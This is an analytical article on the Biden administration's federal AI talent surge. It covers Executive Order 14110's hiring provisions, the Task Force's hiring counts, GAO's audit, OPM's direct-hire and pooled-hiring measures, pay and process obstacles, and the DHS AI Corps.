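# Assessments and criticisms of the US federal AI talent surge

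## What the AI talent surge set out to do

The AI talent surge was the Biden administration's drive to hire people with artificial intelligence skills into US federal agencies. It began on October 30, 2023, when President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on the safe development and use of AI that gave agencies more than a hundred tasks. These included writing rules for the government's own use of AI, testing powerful models, and advising on where the technology might speed up permits or steady the electrical grid. The White House thought agencies had too few people who could do this work. Auditors, research groups and former officials have since disagreed about how much the drive achieved, and much of the disagreement is about what the official hiring numbers count.

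### The order and the Task Force

The talent provisions are in section 10.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023). Biden set deadlines there but no target number of hires. The White House science and budget offices had 45 days to decide which missions most needed AI staff and which skills to recruit first. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring and pay rules, had 60 days to review whether agencies needed faster ways to hire, 90 days to organize a joint recruitment for several agencies, 120 days to issue guidance on pay and 180 days to write a policy on skills-based hiring that would open jobs to people without the usual degrees. Every agency head had to start or expand AI training for existing staff. The Secretary of Defense had to report separately on gaps in defense talent, including the department's difficulties in hiring noncitizens.

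To coordinate this work, Biden told his deputy chief of staff for policy to convene an AI and Technology Talent Task Force. Its members included the director of OPM, the head of the technology arm of the General Services Administration (which runs shared services for other agencies), the White House personnel chief, and representatives of the councils of agency personnel chiefs, data officers and AI officers. The Task Force first met on November 17, 2023, according to *Agencies Are Implementing Management and Personnel Requirements* (2024), an audit of the order's early deadlines by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. The Task Force met weekly at first and monthly from February 2024.

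The Task Force coordinated and tracked the hiring, which agencies and three existing tech talent programs continued to carry out. The US Digital Service, in the Executive Office of the President, hires senior technologists to repair and rebuild public services. The Presidential Innovation Fellows program places senior people in agencies as advisers for a year. The US Digital Corps hires early-career technologists for a two-year fellowship that ends in a permanent federal job.

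On April 26, 2024, the Task Force sent Biden its report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government*, which gave three aims for the surge. The first was to use AI in government, so agencies needed recruits who could assess, pilot and launch AI tools in public services. The second was to build regulatory and policy capacity by hiring people who could write and enforce rules that protect rights, safety and privacy. The third was to strengthen American AI research by hiring staff who could build research infrastructure and oversee federal spending on it.

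### Who counted as AI talent

Those aims call for very different people, so the Task Force counted hires into a broad category, "AI and AI-enabling roles". The term comes from the White House budget office's March 2024 policy on agencies' use of AI and covers anyone whose main duties are "important for successful and responsible AI outcomes". It includes data scientists, statisticians, computer scientists and software engineers. It also includes product managers, program managers who oversee the rollout of new tools, economists and sociologists who study how AI models affect society, lawyers and civil rights specialists who look for bias in algorithms, and technical recruiters who find people for the other roles.

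There is a fair case for this breadth, since an agency that wants to enforce a rule against discriminatory software needs lawyers as much as engineers. But the number of surge hires can be much larger than the number of AI engineers. The Task Force expected the two fellowship programs to bring in 86 fellows under the AI heading, of whom 35 were "AI-specific" and 51 "AI-enabling". If agencies hired in similar proportions (the Task Force published no split for them), somewhat under half of the people in the official totals would be AI specialists in the narrow sense.

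The category did not include every new technologist. The US Digital Service took on 23 during the same months, but the Task Force's table lists only one AI hire for it.

### How a federal hire works, and what OPM changed

To fill an ordinary civil service vacancy, an agency first writes a job description and assigns it an occupational series (1550 for computer scientists, for example) and a grade. The grade determines the salary on the General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, which has 15 grades of ten steps each and a pay ceiling set by law. The agency then advertises the job on USAJOBS, the government's job site. Human resources staff screen the applications, then score and rank the qualified applicants, with an advantage for eligible veterans. The hiring manager chooses from the top of the list, traditionally from the first three names (the "rule of three").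 Background checks, a final offer and a start date follow. The new employee then serves a probationary period, generally the first year but longer for some appointments. Agencies can dismiss employees more easily during this period, which became important in the staff cuts of 2025.

Federal hiring is slow. The average hire took 101 days in 2023, according to *Expanding STEM Talent in the Federal Workforce* (2024), a letter to Biden from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The average was still 87 days in August 2026, Government Executive reported in *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026).

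OPM answered the order with four measures, the most important of which was direct hire authority. When OPM finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need, it can let agencies appoint any qualified applicant without scoring, ranking or veterans' preference, according to its *Direct Hire Authority* page. Agencies must still advertise the job and check that applicants meet the minimum qualifications, and recruits still serve a year's probation. On December 29, 2023, OPM granted this authority across the government for AI jobs at grades GS-9 to GS-15 in four occupations: IT specialist, computer scientist, computer engineer, and management and program analyst. It runs through December 31, 2028, unless OPM ends it earlier. Data scientists and operations researchers come under a separate authority for science and mathematics jobs, with the same end date.

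The four occupations are narrower than the "AI and AI-enabling" category, and none is specifically for lawyers or sociologists. The Task Force reported that agencies used direct hire for about 30% of their AI and AI-enabling job announcements in the first months after the order. The Department of Homeland Security used direct hire to build an "AI Corps" of a planned fifty technologists.

The second measure was the excepted service appointment, a temporary job that an agency fills outside the standard competition. OPM relied on Schedule A, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Excepted Service* (2023) reserves for positions "for which it is impracticable to examine" candidates in the normal way. Accounts of the terms differ. The Task Force described appointments of up to four years and said agencies could modify the qualifications. Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities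 for AI*, a news report on the OPM memo, gave the limit as two years and said the appointments were only for support staff who would assess an agency's AI capacity, study its workforce or bring technical recruits on board. On that reading, an agency could not use the appointments to hire a machine learning engineer.

The third is pooled hiring, which spares agencies from each running the same search. GAO found that ten subject-matter experts from nine agencies met to decide what a federal data scientist should be able to do and how to assess it, and in January 2024 OPM posted one job announcement on USAJOBS. Candidates who pass this kind of assessment can agree to go on a shared list, and any agency with a similar vacancy can hire from it without starting a new search.

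The last measure was guidance on pay. In *Pay Flexibility, Incentive Pay, and Leave and Workforce Flexibility Programs*, OPM director Kiran Ahuja (2024) reminded agencies of the options they already had. For a job that was hard to fill, they could offer a recruitment bonus of up to 25% of basic pay for each year the recruit agreed to stay, up to four years. They could start a recruit above the first step of the grade. They could also repay up to $10,000 a year of federally insured student loans, to a total of $60,000. Most of the options did not need OPM's approval, but larger bonuses and special salary rates for whole occupations did. Ahuja also noted that if OPM had approved direct hire for a position, an agency needed no further evidence that the position was hard to fill.

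### What the official numbers count

The Task Force's April 2024 report contains the only detailed official breakdown of surge hiring. It covers the five months from the signing of the order to the end of March 2024 and includes plans for two later periods.

| Hiring route | Hired, Oct. 30, 2023 – Mar. 31, 2024 | Planned, Apr. – Aug. 2024 | Planned, Sept. 2024 – Sept. 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Digital Service | 1 | 7 | To be determined |
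| Presidential Innovation Fellows | 21 | 13 | To be determined |
| US Digital Corps | 0 | 52 | To be determined |
| Agencies' own hiring | 150+ | No figure | 500+ |
| Total | 172+ | 72+ | 500+ |

Two widely quoted figures come from the bottom row. The 172 people already hired plus the 72 planned by August make 244, the "about 250" of many later accounts. Adding the 500 planned by September 2025 makes 744, or "about 750". More than three quarters of those 744 hires were still only planned when the Task Force wrote. The number 94 causes some confusion. It is the total the tech talent programs expected to hire over the whole period through August, including the 22 people they had hired by March, so adding it to the 172 counts those 22 twice.

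The agencies supplied their own figures, and the Task Force did not describe any check on them. It also left the Department of Defense out of the 500. A footnote separately gives the department's plans for more than 2,500 AI and AI-enabling hires by fiscal year 2024 and more than 9,000 by fiscal year 2025. (The federal fiscal year ends on September 30.) The footnote doesn't make clear whether the second number includes the first. Nextgov/FCW's *Here's how the government's AI and tech hiring surge is going* treated them as separate goals for successive years. Under either reading, Defense's planned hires far exceed every figure in the table, so the size of the surge depends heavily on whether Defense is counted.

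The table counts hires from the day the order was signed, two months before OPM granted direct-hire authority. At the 2023 average hiring time of 101 days, anyone who started work before about February 8, 2024 would have entered the hiring process before the order existed. Agencies were therefore probably already bringing in some of the first 150 agency hires, so the table does not show how many people were hired because of the order.

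Interest from applicants rose quickly. The Innovation Fellows and the Digital Corps together received more than 2,500 applications for AI and AI-enabling roles in the two weeks after the signing. The Digital Service drew 3,109 new applicants, 507 of them with relevant expertise. Agencies told the Task Force that they would need more than 350 additional professionals to meet their current needs, even after the planned 500 hires.

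Later official counts were single totals with no breakdown. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reported over 200 hires on July 26, 2024. It described hiring for national security missions as well as others, so it is unclear whether the total by then included some Defense recruits. On October 30, the order's first anniversary, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported over 250 "AI practitioners". More than 30 people had by then joined the Homeland Security AI Corps. The White House did not explain whether "practitioners" meant the same broad category as before. OPM (2024) repeated the figure of over 250 on November 12, the last official count before the change of administration.

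That is roughly the number the Task Force had expected by the end of August, and about a third of the 750 projected for September 2025, with eleven months left.

President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a successor, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

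## The view that the surge laid sound groundwork, and the reply that it was too small

In September 2024, four months before Trump revoked the order, GAO published the most favorable independent assessment of it. GAO examined 13 of the order's more than one hundred requirements, including seven on talent, and rated all 13 "fully implemented". It wrote in its public summary that agencies were "laying the groundwork for government-wide AI efforts". Defenders of the surge similarly argue that the first year was for putting hiring rules and recruiting channels in place, and that more hires could follow. Critics reply that the number of hires was small even by the agencies' own account of what they needed.

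### What GAO checked

GAO chose requirements that were due by the end of March 2024, affected the whole government and had a clear deliverable. Its auditors collected documents from the responsible agencies, interviewed officials and compared the evidence with the wording of the order. They rated a requirement fully implemented if the evidence satisfied all of it and partially implemented if the evidence satisfied only part of it.

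| Talent requirement | Main evidence GAO cited |
|---|---|
| Identify priority missions, skills and faster hiring routes | Three priority areas, a list of skills and a set of existing hiring programs |
| Convene the Task Force | A first meeting in November 2023 |
| Plan for rapid recruitment | Initial plans and a jobs page on AI.gov |
| Review hiring flexibilities | OPM's account of its review and its direct-hire memo |
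| Consider excepted service appointments | The same memo, which authorized them |
| Coordinate pooled hiring | A joint announcement for data scientists |
| Issue guidance on pay | OPM's February 2024 memo |

OPM comes out of this well. It issued both the direct-hire memo and the pay memo on the last day the order allowed.

But an agency could have delivered everything in the table without hiring anyone, because each item is a meeting, a memo, a plan or an announcement. Two of the 13 requirements asked officials only to "consider" a step. One concerned excepted service appointments, and OPM went further and authorized them. The other asked the Technology Modernization Board, which helps fund agencies' IT projects, to consider giving priority to AI. Officials told GAO that the board had discussed this at two meetings in November 2023, and GAO rated the requirement fully implemented. GAO also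 did not mark agencies down for lateness. The General Services Administration owed a framework for approving AI cloud services in January 2024 and issued it on June 27, and GAO rated that requirement fully implemented.

The March cutoff also left out OPM's policy on skills-based hiring, which was not due until April. GAO repeated the White House budget office's figure of more than 150 hires and predicted that the government was "likely to increase AI expertise". Its audit was meant to check compliance and is good evidence that agencies complied, but it did not measure whether they became better at building, buying or regulating AI.

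### Applicants and the new hiring routes

The rise in applications is stronger evidence that the surge had effects beyond the government's own paperwork. The Task Force reported that AI applications rose by about 288% on average over earlier periods, but it is unclear what that average covers. In the text of its report, the Task Force applied the figure to the tech talent programs in the month after the order, but in its hiring table it gave the same figure as the total for those programs and the agencies' own hiring combined.

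The increases behind the average range from 176% for the Digital Corps to 2,325% for the Digital Service, and an increase as large as the Digital Service's usually means the starting number was tiny. If it refers to the Digital Service's 507 applicants with relevant expertise, the earlier number was about 21 (507 divided by 24.25). A smaller reported increase is probably more reliable. Applications for AI and AI-enabling roles from January through March 2024 were double those in similar periods of 2022 and 2023.

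Some of the increase may have come from the layoffs at technology companies in 2023. After those layoffs, the nonpartisan Tech Talent Project led a coalition that ran online job fairs to connect technologists with agencies. The project's co-founder Jennifer Anastasoff, who had helped start the Digital Service, said in Government Executive's *Agencies get creative to recruit AI experts* that people had told her for a decade that technologists did not want government jobs. The applications suggest that many did, so a shortage of applicants does not explain why the Digital Service had made only one AI hire by the end of March 2024.

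In the same article, Pat Tamburrino, a former chief human capital officer at the Defense Department, said the Task Force "did all the right things". Tamburrino found the hiring numbers interesting but thought it mattered more that the Task Force and OPM had set the government up to hire more efficiently from then on. Denise Zheng, chief AI officer at Accenture Federal Services, a contractor that helps agencies adopt AI, called 200 hires impressive when agencies were competing with technology companies, drug companies and universities for the same people.

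If Tamburrino is right, agencies should have used the new hiring routes, and to some extent they did. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, found that nearly 33% of federal job listings that mentioned AI offered some form of expedited hiring, compared with 17% of other technical listings. That is close to the Task Force's figure of about 30% for direct hire. The remaining two thirds or so of AI listings went through the ordinary process.

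OPM met with agencies about their AI staffing in fiscal year 2024 and described the results in *Artificial Intelligence*. Most agencies had focused their recruiting on the chief AI officer, a post the order required, and on core advisory and technical roles in areas such as governance and risk management. Some were also using direct hire and fellowships. This recruiting laid groundwork, since an agency needs someone in charge before it can build a team, but it was far from large-scale recruitment of engineers.

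Pooled hiring has lasted. CDO Magazine reported that in 2026 OPM told agencies to fill at least 60% of competitive-service hires from shared lists of candidates and to use validated technical assessments for all external candidates. The surge is only part of the reason, because the target applies to every occupation and the Chance to Compete Act of 2024 also pushed agencies toward skills-based hiring.

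### Hires against need

The Task Force itself supplied the best numbers for the argument that the surge was too small. Agencies outside Defense planned 500 hires and said they needed 350 more. Even if they had made every planned hire, they would have met about 59% of their stated need for 850 people.

The total need comes to about 1,000 people, including the roughly 150 whom agencies had already hired. The last official count, in November 2024, was a little over 250 hires, about a quarter of that need. The comparison is rough because every figure is a minimum and the 250 probably includes fellows from the tech talent programs as well as agencies' own recruits. The early hires were also spread thinly: by the Task Force's April 2024 report, just over 15 agencies had hired at least one AI or AI-enabling employee, an average of about ten each.

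The agencies estimated their own needs, and the Task Force did not explain how they did so. An agency that hopes for a bigger budget has a reason to overestimate its needs. One that has barely begun to use AI may not know what staff it needs.

Defense planned more than 9,000 hires by fiscal year 2025, more than 18 times the civilian effort's 500. That figure is a poor standard for judging the civilian agencies, because it may reflect a loose definition of AI work as much as a large need. GAO found in December 2023 that Defense had not finished defining or identifying its AI workforce. As a result, according to FEDweek's summary, the department could not answer basic questions such as which positions require AI skills and what it will need in future. By August 2024, Defense had carried out none of GAO's three recommendations.

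The Task Force also ran a short survey of 161 federal employees in 36 agencies. More than half believed their organizations lacked the right positions to build, manage or procure AI. More than half had no generative AI tools at work or did not know of any. About half had no access to the data, software or computing power needed to build, test or audit AI, and about as many said there was no clear process for requesting access.

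The survey's 161 respondents amount to between four and five per agency, too few to compare agencies. The Task Force described them only as a subset of the federal workforce and gave no response rate or method of selection. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so "over half" could easily be under half. The survey was also taken only once, within six months of the order, so it cannot show whether the surge improved matters. Its most useful finding may be the one about equipment, because a data scientist without data or computing power can do little, and hiring more of them does not solve that problem. The Task Force likewise wrote that the new staff would need adequate data, computing power and infrastructure to be effective.

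Money also limited the surge's size, because Biden could order agencies to recruit but only Congress could provide new money for salaries. The Task Force asked Congress to fund the surge and pointed to Biden's budget request for fiscal year 2025, which included $20 million for AI and tech talent at the Digital Service, $8 million for AI hires on digital service teams at eleven agencies, and $2 million to expand the two fellowship programs. It also wanted Congress to lift a legal cap on the fund that supports the fellowships, so they could grow with agencies' demand.

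The surge's few hundred hires look small compared with the growth in agencies' use of AI. Brookings counted 710 uses in the agencies' public inventories for 2023 and more than 3,600 in those for 2025. It judged that much of this growth was likely real, although some probably comes from clearer reporting instructions and the agencies compile the inventories themselves.

One possible answer to this is that agencies buy much of their AI, and an agency that buys its systems needs fewer engineers than one that builds them. Among the 2025 uses for which agencies disclosed who did the development, contractors had worked on about 63%, and on 72% of those in full deployment. Brookings still concluded that agencies need long-term technical staff, partly to oversee the vendors. That is sensible, but it leaves open how many people the job takes. Five people who can tell a good system from a bad one might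 be enough for a small agency but far too few for Veterans Affairs.

### What the job listings add

The official hiring counts stop in November 2024. Job listings cover earlier and later dates, and Brookings used them to trace federal demand for AI skills. It collected more than 165,000 listings posted on USAJOBS between January 1, 2016 and March 10, 2026. These were in seven occupations where AI staff were most likely to work: data science, computer science, computer engineering, IT management, operations research, statistics, and management and program analysis. Brookings then filtered the listings with keywords that a language model drafted and the study's author revised. This left more than 56,000 technical listings, of which a little over 1,600 explicitly mentioned AI.

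That is just under 3%, but the figure understates the surge because it averages in years such as 2016, when no listing mentioned AI. By 2024 the share had reached about 8%. The number of AI listings rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024. Brookings described this 73% increase as nearly double and attributed it to the surge. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since AI listings had been growing for years and the comparison starts two years before the order.

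From the start of 2025 to March 2026, agencies posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise. That is about 11 a month, compared with 26 or 27 AI listings a month in 2024. The two categories may not match exactly, because Brookings specified full-time roles only for the later period, but the gap is wide enough that AI listings almost certainly fell. Overall federal hiring also fell during that period.

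The number of listings can differ from the number of hires, however, because an agency may cancel a vacancy, fail to fill it, advertise it twice or hire several people from one listing. The pooled data scientist announcement, for example, would count once however many agencies hired from it. The seven occupations leave out many AI-enabling roles, such as lawyers and economists. A keyword search misses AI jobs with vague descriptions, and Brookings found that some recent listings for jobs meant to speed up AI adoption mentioned neither AI nor technology. The listings are better evidence of whether demand was rising or falling than of how many people joined.

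### The missing job series and forecast

In Nextgov/FCW's *OPM pushes ahead on AI workforce policy, but key deliverables are overdue* (2024), Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who directs the university's RegLab, praised OPM's response to the order, including direct hire. But he objected that OPM had still not met older obligations under the AI in Government Act of 2020. Ho wrote that without a workforce forecast and an occupational series for AI, the talent surge could turn into a "talent blip".

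The Act had given OPM 18 months, until July 2022, to identify the skills AI work requires, create an AI job series or update an existing one, estimate the number of AI employees in each agency, and forecast each agency's needs two and five years ahead. OPM published the skills list, 43 general and 14 technical competencies, in July 2023, about a year late. Representative Nancy Mace, who chaired the House subcommittee on government technology, complained at a hearing that OPM had neither identified the gaps in AI talent nor created the series, MeriTalk reported. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) made a similar finding that December and recommended that OPM finish the work.

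These details affect whether the government can plan its AI workforce. If AI staff are spread across the series for IT specialists, computer scientists and program analysts, OPM can't easily count them, see how many leave or compare their pay. A forecast gives agencies a hiring target after the initial enthusiasm has passed. Data science received its own series after Congress required one, and according to Brookings, this helped make skills, qualifications and pay consistent across agencies.

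OPM disagreed about the series. It told GAO that a single series was "not conducive to individual agency needs and missions", since AI work turns up in many occupations. Instead, in April 2024, associate director Veronica Hinton (2024) issued *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance*, which let agencies add "Artificial Intelligence" in parentheses to an existing job title if the employee did AI work most of the time. Hinton maintained that this met the requirements of the Act. Later that year OPM took the same approach to civil engineers, publishing a list of AI skills for them without changing the occupation.

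OPM has a reasonable point, because an economist who studies AI and an engineer who builds it have little in common as employees, and putting both in one job series could make hiring harder. But the label in parentheses is a poor way to count AI workers. Under Hinton's guidance, a position can qualify as AI work if such work takes up at least 25% of the employee's time, while the title requires a majority. A count based on titles would therefore miss someone who spends a third of the week on AI.

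The forecast was less disputed. OPM told Nextgov/FCW in February 2024 that it had finished the estimates and forecasts, although GAO had seen no documentation two months earlier. By May GAO accepted that both existed, so OPM had met that part of Ho's criticism. But Hinton handled them separately from the public guidance, and outsiders still complain about missing information. Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) argued that agencies do not give Congress enough information on hiring challenges, occupations or talent gaps for it to legislate well.

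GAO did not accept that OPM had dealt with the job series, and its tracking entry, last updated in May 2024, lists the combined recommendation on the series, estimate and forecast as open. GAO closed two related recommendations after OPM published an inventory of programs that rotate staff between agencies and advice on using them to spread AI expertise. Across the government, the December 2023 audit made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had carried out four of them by August 2024. The number was still four in July 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

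In April 2026, OPM director Scott Kupor replaced the standard for IT specialists, a series that many AI staff use, with one meant to cover newer work, including AI (*Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*, 2026). The Act allows OPM to update an existing series instead of creating one, so this may satisfy GAO's recommendation, although Kupor cited other laws and orders as the reason for the change. A separate AI series looks less likely than before. OPM's *Modernization and Consolidation of Occupational Series* described many series as low-use, outdated or overlapping, and in November 2026 the agency began reviewing more than 600 series, according to Federal News Network's *OPM launches first cycle of governmentwide job series review* (2026).

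Forecasting has moved closer to what Ho wanted. In August 2026 OPM directed agencies to put technology recruiting at the center of their staffing plans (Newhouse, 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans*). Each annual plan must now include a detailed hiring forecast, and agencies must report on their hiring every quarter (FEDmanager, *OPM Pushes Agencies to Prioritize Tech Hiring in New Workforce Planning Guidance*). Kupor expects this to show which critical skills are in highest demand across the government. For AI, that will depend on whether agencies can identify the AI jobs in their plans.

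## The view that pay, hiring rules and clearances held the surge back

People who think the surge fell short have blamed low pay, slow hiring procedures and security clearances, but they disagree about which held it back most. The disagreement matters because only Congress can raise the legal limits on pay, while OPM and the agencies could fix much of the hiring process themselves.

### Pay

The AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded in April 2024 that for technical roles the government "cannot match private sector compensation". General Schedule salaries are capped at $197,200 in 2026. An engineer hired at that salary with the standard maximum recruitment bonus, 25% of basic pay for each of four years, would earn $246,500 a year, or $986,000 over four years, ignoring raises. That four-year total is slightly less than the $1 million signing bonuses that Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy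 chief technology officer, attributed to OpenAI in her Senate testimony, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience* (2024).

This comparison uses extreme cases on both sides. Few engineers get million-dollar signing bonuses, and few federal recruits start at the pay ceiling with the full bonus. The direct-hire authority for AI jobs also covers positions as low as GS-9, where pay is far lower.

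The Task Force wanted Congress to narrow the gap. OPM had sent Congress a proposal to raise the limits on special salary rates for cybersecurity, IT, science and engineering jobs, on pay for positions that need extremely rare expertise, and on student loan repayments. OPM also wanted to let agencies approve larger retention bonuses themselves, and to create new payments for critical skills and for being on call. Several of these changes would help agencies keep staff as much as recruit them.

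Pahlka, by then a senior fellow at two think tanks, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) and the Niskanen Center, agreed that the government would probably never compete on pay. But the people who attract million-dollar bonuses mostly develop and train models, which agencies will rarely do. Agencies need people who can put companies' models to use, such as product managers, service designers and data engineers, whose skills command a much smaller premium. Such roles make up a good part of the surge's "AI and AI-enabling" category.

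An agency that tests the most powerful AI models for dangerous abilities wants to hire some of the same people as the companies that build them. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report from the Institute for Law & AI, judged that keeping hundreds of AI security specialists on the federal payroll at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. Pay is therefore a severe obstacle to hiring a small group of specialists and a milder one for most of the people the surge was trying to hire.

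The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had already tried paying more. Its Cybersecurity Service, launched in November 2021, has its own personnel system with what the department calls market-sensitive pay. Hysen (2024), the department's chief information officer, told a House committee that by May 2024 the service had received nearly 25,000 applications, made just over 345 initial job offers and brought 189 people on board. That is about six new employees a month over two and a half years. Cybersecurity is a different field from AI, and a new personnel system takes time to build, but DHS hired slowly despite having plenty of applicants and more freedom on pay than most agencies.

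### Pahlka's case against the hiring process

Pahlka thought agencies were losing candidates mainly because of their own procedures. She testified that the government "competes remarkably well" for technologists by offering them a mission. The Tech Talent Project, the nonprofit behind the online job fairs, had a backlog of technology leaders who wanted public-sector jobs. Most of them were stuck in hiring processes that could easily take nine months or longer.

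Pahlka also told the senators that for 90% of open, competitive job announcements across the government, agencies relied solely on a résumé review by a human resources generalist and a questionnaire in which applicants rated their own skills. Applicants who know the system paste the wording of the job description into their résumés and rate themselves "master" at everything. Well-qualified applicants who don't know these tricks fail the first screen. The hiring manager then receives a list with nobody suitable on it, rejects it and starts again. Pahlka blamed this for the failure of half of all federal hiring actions.

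In *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, a 2026 FAS article, a former White House budget office official gives the example of a nationally recognized programmer. The Defense Department at first rejected the programmer because the résumé's wording did not match OPM's classification keywords.

Pahlka's 90% figure comes from a General Services Administration dashboard and covers all occupations, so the share for AI jobs could differ. Her testimony cites no source for the claim that half of hiring actions fail. Her nine-month figure is far above the 2023 average of 101 days, but both could be correct if senior technologists wait much longer than typical recruits or if the average leaves out searches that ended without a hire.

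The Task Force's report gives some support to Pahlka's view. At a "Tech to Gov" job fair in the fall of 2023, 32 federal agencies advertised about 100 AI and technology roles to 4,500 prospective applicants, which led to more than a hundred hires. At these fairs, agencies interview candidates one to one, and some check qualifications and make tentative offers on the spot. An April 2024 fair specifically for AI talent drew over 800 technologists and led to more than 1,700 screening calls, interviews and other contacts. The jobs came with ordinary federal pay, but unlike in the usual process, recruiters met candidates directly and agencies were ready to hire.

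In 2019, the US Digital Service and OPM began testing a better way to judge candidates, with subject-matter experts leading the assessments. Under the method described in USDS's *Changing how the government hires technical talent*, these experts work with human resources staff to define what the job requires, then review résumés and phone interviews themselves. Only applicants who pass count as qualified. This directly addresses the self-rating problem, but FAS points out that it takes many hours from experts who have other work. An agency with no AI specialists also has nobody to judge applicants for its first AI job. In an FAS memo, *Onboarding Critical Talent in Days*, Hartwig (2024) suggested borrowing experts from several agencies to vet candidates for all of them.

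### What direct hire leaves in place

Direct hire authority removes the scoring and ranking of applicants, so inflated self-ratings do less harm. A manager who finds a strong engineer far down the pile of applications can hire that person.

The steps before and after the ranking remain, including deciding who meets the minimum qualifications. If a generalist decides this from résumés, a programmer whose résumé has the wrong keywords can still be screened out.

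Pahlka also objected that, under OPM's December 2023 memo, agencies could not combine the new authority with pooled hiring, so each would have to run a separate hiring action for every open position. Agencies therefore could not use the surge's two main shortcuts together, at least at the start. Pahlka wanted Congress to ask OPM which powers and resources it needed to fix this, and then to ask about the next obstacle.

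Agencies advertised roughly 30% of surge jobs under direct hire, but the Task Force did not report whether those jobs filled faster than the rest. That comparison would have been the most useful one for settling whether hiring rules held the surge back.

### The DHS AI Corps

The AI Corps comes closest to a test of direct-hire authority, since the Task Force called it one of the most successful uses of that authority. It also had strong support from Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas. He went to Silicon Valley in February 2024 to recruit for it, with a goal of hiring at least 50 AI experts that year, according to Axios' *Homeland Security seeks AI talent from Silicon Valley* (2024).

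Axios' *DHS hires first 10 AI Corps members* (2024) reported that the department announced its first ten hires on June 25, about twenty weeks later. By the end of October, after nearly nine months, it had more than 30, around three fifths of the target. This was a respectable pace for a new federal team, but hiring still took months even with direct hire.

A lack of interest did not hold the surge back. The Corps received more than 14,000 applications, many from employees of companies such as Meta and Google, and had 50 positions at its height, according to FedScoop's *Secret Service begins recruiting for AI working group*. That is about 280 applications for each position. These numbers support Pahlka's view that mission can offset pay, though applying takes little effort. They also don't measure how many of the best candidates turned down an offer once they saw the salary.

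Members of the Corps built DHSChat, the department's internal generative AI system, in less than six months. Abigail Haddad, a former machine learning engineer on the team, recalled in FedScoop's *How to make Tech Force work* that almost a third of the Corps worked on it at one point.

Haddad also described an obstacle that higher pay and faster hiring would not have removed. The team's leaders spent nearly nine months trying to set up a computing environment where engineers could train and deploy models, and it was still not working when Haddad left. Haddad heard that the department later canceled the project because the office could not find money for a contractor to serve as its dedicated security officer. This is one engineer's account, but it fits the complaints about equipment in the Task Force's survey. Pahlka similarly described an earlier recruit, the software expert Jez Humble,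 who spent most of his time in government on administrative disputes. In one, he argued for two hours with a contracting officer who would not buy cloud computing without a fixed quantity to order.

FedScoop wrote in March 2026 that reports suggested the Corps had disbanded and that DHS had reassigned the remaining members. DHS did not answer questions about it. Haddad also counts the Corps among the teams the Trump administration dismantled. The Secret Service, which is part of DHS, has since started recruiting a ten-person AI group on the same model. The Secret Service's chief AI officer, Chris Kraft, previously led the Corps.

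### Why pooled hiring often disappointed

Pooled hiring could reduce the time agencies waste by running a separate search for every vacancy. FAS supports the idea but calls its record "uneven". The Biden administration used it most ambitiously to staff its infrastructure programs, for which OPM worked with seven agencies that hired roughly 5,000 people. The Agriculture Department hired 39 human resources specialists from a single shared list. In other cases, agencies duplicated one another's work or took so long to make offers that candidates' eligibility ran out.

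According to FAS, the main fault is that agencies share only the list of candidates. Each agency then conducts its own interviews and makes offers on its own schedule. Many agencies also distrust a list they did not help create. OPM's guidance requires them to verify that the original assessment suits their vacancy, and some turned this check into a second or third round of screening, which could take more work than starting from scratch.

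Other agencies asked for candidates and then hired slowly or changed their plans. OPM announced the list of candidates to senior personnel officials, but the news never reached many hiring managers, and the hiring software did not alert them either. A manager could advertise for a data scientist while a list of qualified data scientists went unused. In August 2024 OPM and the White House budget office told agencies to check for existing lists before starting a new search, but agencies mostly did not do so.

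The article carries weight because its author worked on the policy it criticizes. When agencies complained that pooled hiring was hard, officials sent them more guidance and webinars instead of redesigning it. However, most of the examples come from infrastructure and permitting, so they show how the surge's pooled hiring could have failed but not how often it did.

FAS wants agencies to commit funded positions before a pooled search begins, interview candidates on the same days and make offers within 48 hours. It also wants the software to show managers any suitable list before they can post a new job. Hartwig went further and proposed making shared lists the default for all critical, scientific and national security roles. Hartwig argued that once a candidate is on such a list, the only remaining delay is the agency's onboarding, which some agencies already complete in days.

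### Talent teams and the AI Talent Act

OPM's *Updated guidance on establishing agency talent teams* (2026) assigns the work of carrying out these changes to small groups of hiring specialists inside each department, who are to promote shared lists and teach managers to use them. FAS notes that every administration of the past decade has called for such teams. They have usually lacked a budget, direct access to hiring managers and the authority to override established practices, and teams without these end up writing reports and holding workshops.

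Mattingley (2026) reached a similar judgment in *From the trenches*, written for the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve the civil service. Mattingley writes that after decades of well-meant initiatives, hiring is no easier, agencies still lack the resources for skills-based hiring, and "workarounds remain the norm". By this account, the surge's direct hires and special appointments were the latest workarounds, and the ordinary process changed little.

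A bipartisan group in Congress took up the talent-team idea on December 10, 2025, when Representatives Sara Jacobs and Jay Obernolte, Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted, and two other House members introduced the AI Talent Act. Jacobs' office presents the bill as a way to identify and hire qualified candidates faster (*Bipartisan and Bicameral Bill to Recruit Top AI Talent to Federal Government*, 2025). According to a summary by congress.wiki, a site that tracks legislation, the bill would let agencies create technology and AI talent teams and would require OPM to set up a central one to run pooled hiring and shared assessments. Subject-matter experts could design and run technical tests for particular jobs.

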